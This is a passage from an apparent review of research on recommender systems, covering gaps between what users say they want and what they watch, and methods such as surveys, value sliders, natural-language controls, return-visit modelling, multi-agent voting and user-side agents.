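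This failure is different from impulse. Someone who writes a careful rebuttal may be acting deliberately, but the system wrongly treats the rebuttal as approval. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 actions by 149 people, which would include about 65 replies, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test.

### Young adults curate a feed for someone else

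*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a study of 20 people aged 19 to 24 in the United States. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

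Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap if the person engaged with a low-quality type of post in the mock feed and then gave that type one coin or none. They excluded four people without a gap because they wanted to study how people explain it, so the final sample can't show how common the gap is.

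Before interviews began, 34 of the 38 people who had passed the other checks met this definition, but it is easy to meet. Someone who spreads ten coins over eight posts as evenly as possible gives only one coin to six of them, so a single tap on a low-quality post could be enough.

In the interviews, each participant chose one of three invented personas: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants described the values that should guide the persona's feed, then ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts. Afterwards they compared their feed with one that ranked the posts by the engagement each had originally received on Facebook.

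The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random orderings did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants also found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement feed. This comparison favours the participants' feeds, because they had just been designed for the persona and the engagement feed wasn't personalised.

Four participants produced something close to an engagement feed. Two of them were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but couldn't recognise the content that would give them one, because they didn't know which news outlets were reliable.

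Kim and colleagues used personas to discourage participants from giving answers that made them look good. But choosing for a persona measures what people think someone else should see, which may explain a difference from the Twitter audit. Kim and colleagues' participants included about as much material from both political sides as the engagement feed did, whereas Twitter users who rated tweets for themselves wanted less from the other side. People may value balance in principle but enjoy it less in their own feed.

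### Stated interests in a news app

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses ordinary records from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. Users had selected the news categories that interested them, and 698 had both a profile and usable clicks.

For 77% of these users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, because a single category received 69% of all clicks. The match fell to 62% when Park replaced each user's list of interests with another user's, and to 55% with lists of the same length drawn according to each category's popularity. Stated interests therefore help predict what users click, but less than the 77% suggests.

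Users' stated categories did worse at describing the range of what they clicked. Park compared each user's stated categories with their three most-clicked ones using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Someone who selects science, health and sport but mostly clicks politics, science and business has one category in common out of five, an overlap of 0.2. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists.

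Users also had a profile that weighted each category. The cosine similarity between these weights and users' clicks averaged 0.45, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Part of the mismatch comes from sparse data, since the Jaccard overlap rose to 0.31 among users with at least ten clicks.

The app's layout probably explains some of the rest. About 65% of clicks came from headline sections, where users choose among the day's prominent stories. Clicks through category tabs fitted users' weighted profiles better than clicks on headlines did. A user who opens the science tab has already chosen science as a topic, but may tap a headline about an earthquake without any lasting interest in geology.

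The recommender had less influence. Where Park could make the comparison, only 11% of clicked articles appeared in that day's recommendation list, and 9% would have appeared there by chance. Even when a clicked article was on the list, the user may not have seen the recommendation before clicking.

The app kept only the latest version of each profile, so Park can't tell whether a mismatch reflects a changed interest or an inaccurate statement. The log also didn't record how long people read, so it wouldn't show if a user abandoned each of ten political stories after a sentence and spent half an hour on the one science article.

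### Reasons to distrust what users say

Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their statements, because statements may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Mara might say "more science" because it makes her sound curious. A private question in an app puts less pressure on her than an interview, but she may still answer in a way that flatters herself.

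People also forget some of their interests. A user filling in a profile may select politics and sport, and think of health only when a relative falls ill. Listing a topic is therefore stronger evidence of interest than omitting it is of a lack of interest. If Mara had left music off her list, the service shouldn't have concluded that she disliked it.

Many survey questions are also vague. Someone asked whether they want "tweets like this one" might be judging the topic, the author, the tone or the joke. Mara didn't say how much more science she wants, so going from 20 science clips to either 25 or 70 would literally satisfy her answer. She also didn't say whether she wants longer lectures or short experiments.

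Users' answers can also ignore effort and trade-offs. Someone can ask for science clips on a Sunday afternoon without considering the concentration needed to watch them after work on Tuesday. The ten coins in the young-adult study partly address this because giving a coin to one post leaves fewer for the others, but participants don't have to spend an evening with what they chose. Mara might answer differently if the service asked whether she would swap ten of her weekday game clips for science clips.

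Some users have no stable preference to report. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues thought that many people lack strong preferences, and another said that someone might feel liberal on some days and something else on others. A single answer from such a user would reflect their mood that day, and the service would be wrong to treat it as a standing instruction.

Mara's log isn't a better guide than her answer by default, because it can't show whether she is happy with the present mix. Her answer is vaguer about how much she wants the mix to change than about the direction. The service should therefore give weight to her answer on the direction, but it needs more evidence before deciding on the amount.

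### Five causes that call for different remedies

Mara's behaviour and her answer may not conflict, because her finish rates concern individual clips and her request concerns the mix. Her higher finish rate for games suggests that she likes the typical game clip more, but she could still be tired of a feed that is three-quarters games.

If there is a real gap, it could have any of these causes:

| Cause | What would be true of Mara | What would help |
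|---|---|---|
| Impulse | Game clips keep her watching after she has had enough | Making it easier to stop, and giving less weight to what she watches on autoplay |
| Exposure | She watches games mainly because the service shows her so many | Correcting for exposure and showing her a different mix |
| Context | She wants games on weekday evenings and science at weekends | Keeping separate preferences for different situations |
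| Disagreement | She comments on game clips that annoy her | No longer counting every comment as approval |
| Misreporting | She asked for science because it sounded better | Asking a more specific question |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. If Mara misreported her wishes and the service treats her as lacking self-control, it will fill her feed with science clips that she swipes past. If she does watch on impulse and the service treats her stated wishes as misreported, it will show her more games. Her sessions will probably get longer, which will look like evidence that it chose correctly. If her preferences depend on when she watches, averaging them will give her too much science on Tuesday and too many games on Sunday.

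Several causes can also operate at once. For example, the Twitter audit shows that users didn't want some of the political tweets the algorithm chose, by their own account. It can't show how many of those tweets they had engaged with on impulse and how many had provoked them into replying.

A profiler that writes "finishes most game clips; asks for more science" records that what Mara watches differs from what she asks for, but omits most of what could explain the difference. It could also record when she watched each clip, whether autoplay was on, what else the service had shown her, and the exact question she was answering on Sunday.

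## Asking users, prompting reflection and reading return visits

A fuller log would narrow down the reasons for Mara's behaviour, but it would still record only what she did. The service could also ask her about particular clips, let her adjust the feed, prompt her to reflect while she watches, or track when she returns. Some of these are difficult, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems.

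### Surveys and the people who don't answer

A satisfaction survey appears in the feed after a clip, with a question something like "Was this worth your time?" It measures the user's judgement of one clip soon after she saw it. Every question interrupts her, so the service can't ask often. If it asks after one clip in 500 and gets a reply one time in ten, Mara, who sees 80 clips a week, would answer about once every 14 months. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes in-feed surveys as typically too sparse and too general for modelling one person's preferences.

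A service can fill the gaps by training a model on the answers it has. The model takes what the service knows about a user and a clip and predicts the probability that the user would say yes. It can then score every clip for every user, including people who have never answered. But its predictions for Mara are based almost entirely on answers from other people with similar histories. If half of them are glad they watched game clips and half regret it, the model will predict about 50% for all of them, and for Mara too, whichever half she belongs to.

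The prediction can then enter the ranking score next to engagement, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − w) × P(finishes) + w × P(says it was worth it)

Mara finishes 70% of game clips and 50% of science clips. Suppose the model predicts that she would call 40% of the game clips and 80% of the science clips worth her time.

| w | Game clip | Science clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
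| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Games lead science by 0.20 on finishing and trail it by 0.40 on the survey, so the two tie when (1 − w) × 0.20 = w × 0.40, where w is the survey's weight. This gives w = 1/3, and above that weight the service ranks science first. The service can't determine the right weight from these data. If it tries several and keeps the one that produces the longest sessions, it is using engagement to set how much the survey counts.

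The weight also depends on who answers. Suppose 1,000 people see the survey after a game clip and 1,000 after a science clip, and their true opinions match Mara's predicted ones. Contented viewers reply 10% of the time and the others 2%.

| Clip | Contented viewers | "Yes" replies | "No" replies | Apparent satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 400 | 40 | 12 | 77% |
| Science | 800 | 80 | 4 | 95% |

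The gap between science and games shrinks from 40 points to 18, so science now needs a weight of about 0.52 to overtake games. A service that had settled on 0.4 would rank games first because of who replied. If only satisfied viewers answered, both kinds of clip would score 100%, and games would stay ahead at any weight below 1.

In principle, the service could correct this by weighting each reply by the inverse of the reply rate, as it can with exposure, so the 12 complaints would count as 12 / 0.02 = 600. But it doesn't know the 2% reply rate, because a discontented viewer who ignores the survey looks the same as a contented one who ignores it. It could pay a small random sample of users to answer every question and compare the results, but this would still miss people who have already left the service.

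### Buttons and sliders

Pressing a "not interested" button takes one tap, which the service can use as a strong negative label for that clip. The label is hard to generalise from, since Mara might press the button because of the game, the presenter, or having just seen three clips of the same match. Barua and colleagues say that people rarely use such buttons, partly because they can't see what a tap changes. They also cite earlier research suggesting that negative feedback on YouTube has little effect.

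Some networks offer broader choices. Bluesky lets users subscribe to different feed algorithms, and outside tools such as Graze let them build their own. Building a feed takes effort, and only a small fraction of users on such platforms ever do it.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave people a slider for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined list. Users set each slider between −1 (less of the value) and 1 (more), and an LLM scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value. A post's total was the sum of its value scores, each multiplied by the user's slider setting for that value.

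Users set the weights themselves, so the service doesn't have to infer them from a log, but it still has to label the posts correctly. On a set of posts that people had also labelled, the LLM's scores were on average closer to the consensus than a single annotator's. The LLM did slightly worse only on stimulation, hedonism and achievement, which are the values game clips are most likely to express.

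The scale also doesn't distinguish posts that oppose a value from posts unrelated to it. A post that attacks tradition and a post about the weather both score 0 on tradition, so a user can't use the tradition slider to avoid the attacks.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise feeds ranked by particular values. In the first experiment, 141 people on Twitter/X took a values questionnaire and then saw pairs of feeds made from their own timelines. One feed followed a value they held strongly, and the other used the platform's ranking. They identified the value-based feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved several. A user who adjusts many sliders may therefore have trouble telling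 whether they work.

The comparison task asked people to recognise a feed, not to say which feed they would rather read. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the correlation between slider settings and questionnaire answers averaged only 0.39, which suggests that a personality-style questionnaire can't replace the sliders. For example, someone may value security in life without wanting to read about burglaries.

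Engagement could be another weight in this score, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues left it out because every post came from the platform's "For You" feed, which had already selected for engagement. Relying on that feed also limits the sliders, which can only reorder what the platform has retrieved. If the platform retrieved no science clips for Mara, no slider setting would show her any.

### Requests in the user's own words

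Users can't express a condition such as "science at weekends, games after work" with sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest natural language for such preferences, and *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a way to control recommenders.

In a simple version, an LLM reads the request and each candidate clip and estimates how well the clip fits the request. Suppose Mara writes, "More science I could explain to a friend, fewer match highlights." The LLM might give a clear clip about tides 0.9, a documentary on game design 0.7, a dull lecture 0.3 and match highlights 0.1. The service can add this estimate to the clip's ranking score as a third term with its own weight.

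Running an LLM over hundreds of candidates is slow and expensive, so a service would probably apply it to a shortlist or train a cheaper model to copy its judgements. The user also has to know what she wants and put it into words. Her request can go out of date. For example, a student might ask for chemistry before an exam and still have a feed full of it months later. Barua and colleagues argue that settings outside the feed generally have this problem, because even people who were keen to set them up gradually forget to revisit them.

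### Compass: prompts during viewing

Compass is a browser extension that tries to keep such requests up to date by asking about them while the user watches YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The user in Barua and colleagues' running example happens to want much the same as Mara, more science facts and fewer video games. For Mara, it would work like this:

1. She types a short title, such as "science facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". An LLM expands the title into a rubric of up to five bullet points, each describing a kind of clip.
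2. YouTube's page loads a queue of clips before she reaches them. Compass reads each clip's title, description and tags along with three still images, and an LLM turns them into a short description.
3. Compass converts the description and the preference into vectors and measures their similarity. If a clip is clearly about science, it shows a small label that she can correct. If the similarity is near the cut-off, it asks whether she wants more clips like this one.
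4. Her answer becomes an example, and the LLM revises the rubric to fit. If she says yes to a clip about why Roman roads lasted, the rubric might gain a bullet point on history. The LLM may change its own bullet points but not ones that she wrote.
5. If she likes or dislikes a clip, Compass may suggest a new preference. It also shows periodic summaries of what she has been watching.

Compass has no access to YouTube's reward model, so it changes the recommender's inputs and outputs instead. When fewer than 6% of the clips in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable clips, and watches and likes them. YouTube's recommender treats this as Mara's own behaviour, so the platform's records include clips she never saw. If this doesn't change the feed, Compass inserts matching clips directly. It deletes clips that match an "Avoid" preference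 before they reach the screen.

In a test on 408 pairs of preferences and clips that participants had labelled, matching worked better with the preference's bare title (an AUC of 90%) than with the rubric an LLM had expanded from it (84%). For a broad title such as "lifestyle", the rubric added sleep, stress and healthy eating, whether or not the user cared about them. Barua and colleagues kept the rubrics because people can read and edit them. A service that uses an LLM to write profiles may also have to choose between a readable description and an accurate one.

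### The ten-day study

Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a reduced version to seven, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. People using the reduced version could write preferences, and the system made one round of simulated signals for each new "See More" preference. After that, they had to update their preferences and press a button to realign the feed. They pressed it fewer than twice each on average, and one participant forgot that the system existed.

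| Measure | Compass | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Wanted clips, share of clips watched | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Wanted clips, share of watch time | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated signals per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The gap in refinements is smaller than it looks, because 76 of the 92 refinements by Compass users marked a clip as a good or bad example, which the reduced version doesn't seem to have allowed. The other 16 were edits, renamings and pauses, or 2 per person, compared with 0.14 in the reduced version. People still did more with Compass, but mostly by answering on-screen prompts. They swiped past 72% of the prompts. They gave usable feedback on a third of the prompts about uncertain matches and 9% of those about confident ones, so asking about uncertain matches seems a good use of their attention.

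The "wanted" label also needs careful interpretation because it came from a classifier, not from participants rating the clips they watched. The classifier counted a clip as wanted if it resembled one of the participant's "See More" preferences. On the labelled pairs, 79% of its matches were correct, and it found 59% of the relevant clips. It also works much like the matching inside Compass, so it would often count a clip that Compass surfaced by mistake as wanted.

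With 15 people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 48 percentage points for the difference in wanted clips. The difference might also shrink with time, since feeds in the reduced version started far behind but gained about six points per session, while Compass feeds stayed level. At that rate, the gap would have closed after a few more sessions.

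The sample was also narrow. The researchers recruited through personal connections and word of mouth, and 14 of the 15 participants were aged 18 to 24. All 15 used a desktop browser, although most people watch short videos on phones. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive and say that longer studies should check whether use continues after the novelty wears off.

A larger study of the same design still couldn't separate the prompts' effect from the signals', because Compass users received both the prompts and over three times as many rounds of simulated signals. Barua and colleagues attribute the better feeds largely to the signals. A third group could receive the signals without any prompts. If its feeds matched as well as those of Compass users, reflection would have added little to the match, though it might still have improved the preferences themselves. Compass users rated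 their control over the feed higher, but their higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent could be due to chance.

Most preferences were about topics rather than pacing or compulsive use. If Mara struggles to stop at ten o'clock, a feed with more science may keep her up just as late.

### Inferring utility from return visits

Unlike surveys, controls and prompts, return visits don't need the user's attention, and every service already records them. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier et al., 2024) proposes using them to separate utility from impulse. It assumes that a session that only held Mara's attention may bring her back within hours, while one that was useful to her makes her more likely to return for days afterwards.

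PrefRec also used return visits, but it rewarded the recommender for them directly. Agarwal and colleagues treat them as evidence about earlier sessions. Their model is a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events, much as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks:

visit rate = μ + sum over past visits of [a₁b₁ × exp(−b₁s) + a₂b₂ × exp(−b₂s)]

Here μ is the user's base rate of visits and s is the time since each past visit. A session's moreishness triggers a₁ extra visits on average, and its utility triggers a₂. These effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂ respectively, and the model assumes b₁ is larger.

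This example uses Agarwal and colleagues' simulation settings of b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, with time measured in days. Suppose a session of game clips has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a session of science clips has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. The table shows how much each session adds to Mara's rate of visits per day.

| Time since the session | After games | After science |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
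| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session triggers 0.5 extra visits in total, so the sessions can be told apart only by when those visits happen. The method gives each user one vector for moreishness and another for utility. It fits both to make the recorded visit times as likely as possible under the model, then ranks clips by the utility vector alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that both vectors can be recovered from enough data if the two effects fade at different rates, the sessions are varied enough, and what a session contains doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds often break the last condition, because a recommender that learns from Monday's visit shows something different on Tuesday.

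Their experiments used synthetic data generated by the model, so they show that the method works if its assumptions are true. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the errors in both vectors were very large. The experiment that varied the fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app five times a day would take about 560 years to produce that many sessions. A service would have to pool data from similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, and Mara's estimated utility would then again depend on other people.

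Habit is a harder case for the model. Suppose Mara opens the app on the bus every morning, whatever she saw the day before. These visits raise μ and reveal nothing about the clips, so they are useless as data but harmless. Now suppose that months of gripping game clips created the habit, and that each clip strengthens it a little for weeks. The clips' effect on her visits then fades slowly, and the model would count it as utility. The model can separate fast effects from slow ones, but it only assumes that the slow ones are good for her. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave out long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may no longer depend on her experience.

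Return visits can also understate how useful a clip was. A clip that teaches Mara to fix her bicycle may be the most useful thing she sees all year and yet give her no reason to come back.

A user with no alternative causes a different problem. A student whose college posts its lectures only on the app will return for them even if she dislikes everything else in the feed. If she visits more before exams and the service shows more game clips in those weeks, the model may attribute her extra visits to the clips. Even when she comes by choice, returning shows only that the app is better than whatever else she could do with the time. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed with a moreishness of 0.85 drove the user away when her alternative was worth 1 per item, but she would keep coming back if it were worth only 0.5.

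*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models another reason visits can mislead. Visits become more frequent when recommendations are good enough, but heavy use depletes the user's interest. Mara might therefore stay away from the app for a week because she has had enough for now, not because the last clips were bad.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that people may keep returning to a service that doesn't meet their long-term goals. But they cite evidence that utility and retention are positively correlated, and they expect that, across many users, return visits are a better guide to utility than engagement is. A service could check this with the survey. If the slow effect measures utility, clips that score high on it should also get more "worth my time" answers, including from people who open the app every day.

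## Agents that serve different parties

Estimating Mara's utility from her return visits requires pooling her data with other people's. Pooling also settles disagreements between users, even if no designer chose a rule for settling them. A service can make the rule explicit by giving each party its own agent and having the agents vote or negotiate. Users can also influence a recommender from outside, by changing how they click or by having an agent click for them.

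### The voting rule inside a reward model

A reward model often lacks information that affected people's choices, such as who made each choice or on what day. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on many comparisons with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count. In their version of this voting rule, an option's score is its average chance of winning a comparison with another option.

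Suppose 51% of users rank sensational clips first, news second and science last, while the other 49% rank news first, science second and sensational clips last. The service records which of two clips each user picks, but not which group the user belongs to.

| Option | Beats sensational | Beats news | Beats science | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| News | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
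| Science | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

News wins the Borda count, but a majority vote puts sensational clips first because they beat each alternative by 51 to 49. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages gives news a reward of 0.71, sensational clips 0 and science −0.80. The model predicts that users pick news over sensational clips 67% of the time, but they do so 49% of the time.

The majority vote ignores how far down the other 49% rank sensational clips, so these clips win whether that group puts them second or last. The Borda count uses that information, but its result also depends on which other options the service includes. Without science clips, which nobody ranks first, sensational clips would win the Borda count by 51 to 49.

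Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Suppose everyone values their last choice at 0 and their second choice at 1. If fans of sensational clips value their favourite at 10 and news fans value theirs at 2, sensational clips are worth 5.1 on average and news 1.49. If we swap the 10 and the 2, the averages become 1.02 and 5.41. Every comparison is the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the log. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

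They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns to score those answers higher, even though the few students who need the grants lose far more than the others gain. But a rule that gave more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

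The theorem assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared. A recommender's log doesn't meet this assumption because the service decides what users see. If 95% of the comparisons were between sensational clips and news, and the other two pairs made up 2.5% each, the fitted reward would put sensational clips slightly ahead. The service's past choices about what to show can therefore change which group of users has its preferences favored by the fitted reward.

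Hidden context can also exist within one person. If Mara's preferences depend on the day and the model's data doesn't include the day, the model combines her preferences from different days by the same rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. A clip that half the users love and half hate would get a wide range, and one that everyone finds passable would get a narrow range. The designer can tell from a wide range that people disagree, but not who is on which side. To learn that, the service needs to model users separately, or at least give each group its own weights.

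The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the fans of sensational clips, who make up 51% of the population, all pretended to prefer science to news, the score for news would fall from 74.5% to 49%, and sensational clips would win with 51%. More than 47% of the population would have to misreport for this to work, which is unlikely unless they coordinate.

### Agents for travellers, creators and residents

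*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner et al., 2026) proposes giving users, providers and third parties at least one LLM agent each, so that everyone a recommendation affects is represented. In its tourism example, the providers are businesses such as hotels, and the third parties include residents who want fewer crowds. Each agent submits a list of candidate recommendations, and a voting rule combines the lists.

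Forster and colleagues want to compare several rules, including the Borda count and Copeland's rule. Copeland's rule ranks options by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes, and it would put sensational clips first in the example above. The agents can't see one another's policies or preference models, which should make tactical voting harder. The system would also measure how much each party influenced the final ranking. So far this is a conceptual framework without experimental results.

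It draws on SCRUF-D, an earlier design by Aird and colleagues whose agents represent fairness concerns instead of particular people. Forster and colleagues describe an allocation step that selects which concerns matter for a request and an aggregation step that combines the agents' rankings.

On Mara's service, one agent might try to give small science channels 20% of the places in people's feeds. If these channels have recently had only 12%, the agent helps choose the recommendations for the next few requests, especially those from people like Mara who might welcome more science. Once the channels reach 20%, the agent can stop taking part for a while.

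Aird and colleagues used the L½ norm to measure how well the system served all its agents, because it favours outcomes that serve them evenly. For two agents with fairness scores a and b, the norm is (√a + √b)². Two agents at 0.5 each get 2.0, while agents at 0.9 and 0.1 get 1.6 despite having the same average. Aird and colleagues also found that different voting rules led to very different results, so choosing a rule means deciding whose interests count.

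Collab-REC uses repeated negotiation to recommend city trips. Banerjee, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Reconciliation*, describe three LLM agents, which are responsible for personalisation, popularity and sustainability. The process has four steps:

1. Each agent proposes destinations from a catalogue of 200 European cities.
2. A moderator, which is an ordinary program and not an LLM, removes invented cities and scores the rest. The score depends on how well a city fits the request and how reliable the agents that proposed it have been.
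3. The moderator sends the combined list back to the agents, with feedback such as a warning to an agent that rejected too many cities.
4. The agents revise their proposals, and the rounds continue until the list stops improving enough to justify another.

For a traveller who wanted a walkable, little-visited city with museums in September, the first list included Paris, London and Vienna. The final list had Porto, Brno, Bologna and Cluj-Napoca near the top.

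Banerjee and colleagues tested the system with six LLMs on 900 requests from a generated dataset. The match between recommendations and requests improved over the first three or four rounds and then levelled off, while the variety of recommendations kept increasing. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the system recommended 163 cities at least once (81.5% of the catalogue), compared with 132 (66%) in single-shot baselines. Stopping early reduced the time per request for the proprietary models, but only to about 87 seconds.

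The moderator decided whether a city fitted the request, and its judgements also steered the negotiation, so better scores may partly reflect the agents adapting to the moderator. In the example above, the agents had little to disagree about because the traveller had asked for a walkable city with few visitors. A traveller set on Venice in August, when residents want fewer tourists, would be a better test of negotiation.

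None of this is good evidence that an agent represents the party it serves. No traveller or resident took part in the Collab-REC test, and the researchers wrote the agents' aims into the prompts. In SCRUF-D, an agent may pursue its metric perfectly, but the science channels it serves might care more about gaining subscribers than about their share of the feed. Forster and colleagues suggest using surveys, interviews and design workshops to learn what each party wants, and later asking people what they think of the results.

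An agent that serves a single party may still represent people with different interests. Forster and colleagues mention that music copyright policies often treat lyricists, composers and publishers as one group, although their needs differ. A service could show pairs of feeds to a varied sample of creators, ask which they would choose, and check how often their agent makes the same choice. It could also report results separately for small and large creators, since an agent that agrees with most creators could still often disagree with small ones.

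### Agents on the user's side

The agents in these designs run on the platform's servers, so the platform decides who gets an agent and how much each vote counts. A user-side agent avoids this by running on the user's device or on a service she chooses. It can use anything she can see on the platform, but it has no access to the platform's database or other users' logs.

*iAgent* (2025) puts an LLM agent between the user and the platform as a "shield". According to *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026), this agent only reorders the items that the platform presents, so it has the same limit as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders.

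Sato's own system can search further because it uses the lists of related items that many platforms show on each item's page. Suppose Mara asks for five game clips and five science clips. The agent starts with the list next to the clip she is watching and picks the item that seems most likely to lead to science clips. It opens that item's page in the background and adds the related items there to its pool. If it can open eight pages with ten related items on each, it can collect up to 90 clips, counting the starting list, from which it selects the final ten. It judges the clips by their titles and the LLM's existing knowledge, and Mara only has to write her request.

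Sato tested this on datasets of films, music and household goods, with 100 users from each and a simulated platform.

| Goal for a list of ten | Platform's list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | 0% of lists | 68% of lists |
| Different film genres | 5.5 on average | 8.9 on average |
| Different music genres | 2.5 on average | 4.3 on average |
| Five products below the median price and five at or above it | 16% of lists | 64% of lists |

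iAgent scored exactly the same as the platform, but this says little about its quality. The platform supplied ten items and the test counted what was in a list of ten, so no reordering could change the result. Sato also measured the mix of items and not whether people would want them. The prompt can tell the agent to choose only items related to the original, but a balanced list could still be full of bad films.

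The agent can work without the platform's consent as long as it can open the platform's pages. Opening eight extra pages for each request takes time and puts a load on the service. The agent can reduce both by reusing lists that it saved while the user browsed normally. The platform could still block automated visits or stop showing related items. If Mara is logged in, the platform might also treat the agent's background visits as evidence of her own interests.

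### Users who know the service is learning from them

People also try to steer recommenders without an agent. Suppose Mara would enjoy a game clip by 1 unit, but believes that finishing it will replace three science clips in tomorrow's feed with game clips. She would enjoy each science clip by 0.5 units more than the game clip that replaces it. She expects to gain 1 unit today and lose 1.5 tomorrow if she finishes the clip, so she swipes past it. Her swipe then goes into the log as evidence against a clip she would have enjoyed.

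In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this behaviour with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened to songs for two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants that the system would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that it was learning what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a control group nothing about the algorithm.

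All the songs came at random from the same pool, so any systematic difference in behaviour came from what the researchers had told participants. Participants who heard about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who heard about listening time. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. A reward model trained on listening time might underestimate how much they liked the music, because they may have been hurrying to give the system more feedback.

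Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain all of the results, because people who expected recommendations also used the pause, back and skip-ahead controls more, and nobody had told them that the system recorded this. Similarly, the group that was told about listening time used likes less than the control group, although its instructions didn't mention likes.

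In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they try to influence recommenders in everyday life. Some ignore songs they like so that the service won't play too many similar ones. Others browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of TikTok users, nearly 60% of whom said they actively shape their feeds. One respondent pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't enjoy, to get away from darker content. Another was very interested in religion but preferred to keep it off TikTok. Both surveys rely on self-reports from members of online research panels, who may think about algorithms more than most people do.

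Haupt and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which the platform has the same goals as its users. It first shows them varied content to learn their tastes, then makes recommendations assuming they watched what they liked. Suppose most users prefer games, and a minority prefer science but also enjoy games. A science fan who finishes a popular game clip looks like the majority, so she has a reason to skip it and to finish science clips that bore her. She gives up some enjoyment to get better recommendations later, even though nobody in the model is trying to exploit her.

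Haupt and colleagues suggest telling users that the service won't learn from content that almost everyone likes, so they can watch it freely. The service could also give minority interests more weight in its recommendations, or choose early clips that are enjoyable and informative about a user's tastes.

It is unclear how common strategic behaviour is in ordinary use. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues that it is probably limited, partly because people have little incentive to make the effort. The music experiment shows that a short instruction can change what people do for five minutes, but not how often people act strategically over months of casual use. Some users also act strategically to help others. For example, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) discusses people who interact with posts from marginalised users because they believe the algorithm suppresses those posts.

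### When agents do the clicking

Agents can make strategic clicking almost effortless. Suppose Mara tells her agent to get her more science, and overnight it plays 30 science clips to the end in her account, much as Compass sends simulated signals to YouTube. Her log for the week then records 40 of 50 science clips (80%) as finished, compared with 70% of game clips. A reward model fitted to that log would score science above games for her.

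That may be what she asked for, but the evidence is her instruction, not her viewing. The log would contain the same 30 clips if she had given the instruction carelessly or had since changed her mind. Clicks from an agent that explores, as Sato's does, are even harder to interpret, because the agent might open a page only to see what it links to. Once agents click for people, the log reflects each agent's policy, which combines its beliefs about its user with its instructions and its assumptions about the platform.

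Collaborative filtering could also go wrong. If thousands of people use the same agent software, their accounts may look alike because the software explores the same way for all of them. The service could then recommend things to Mara because other users of the same software seemed to like them.

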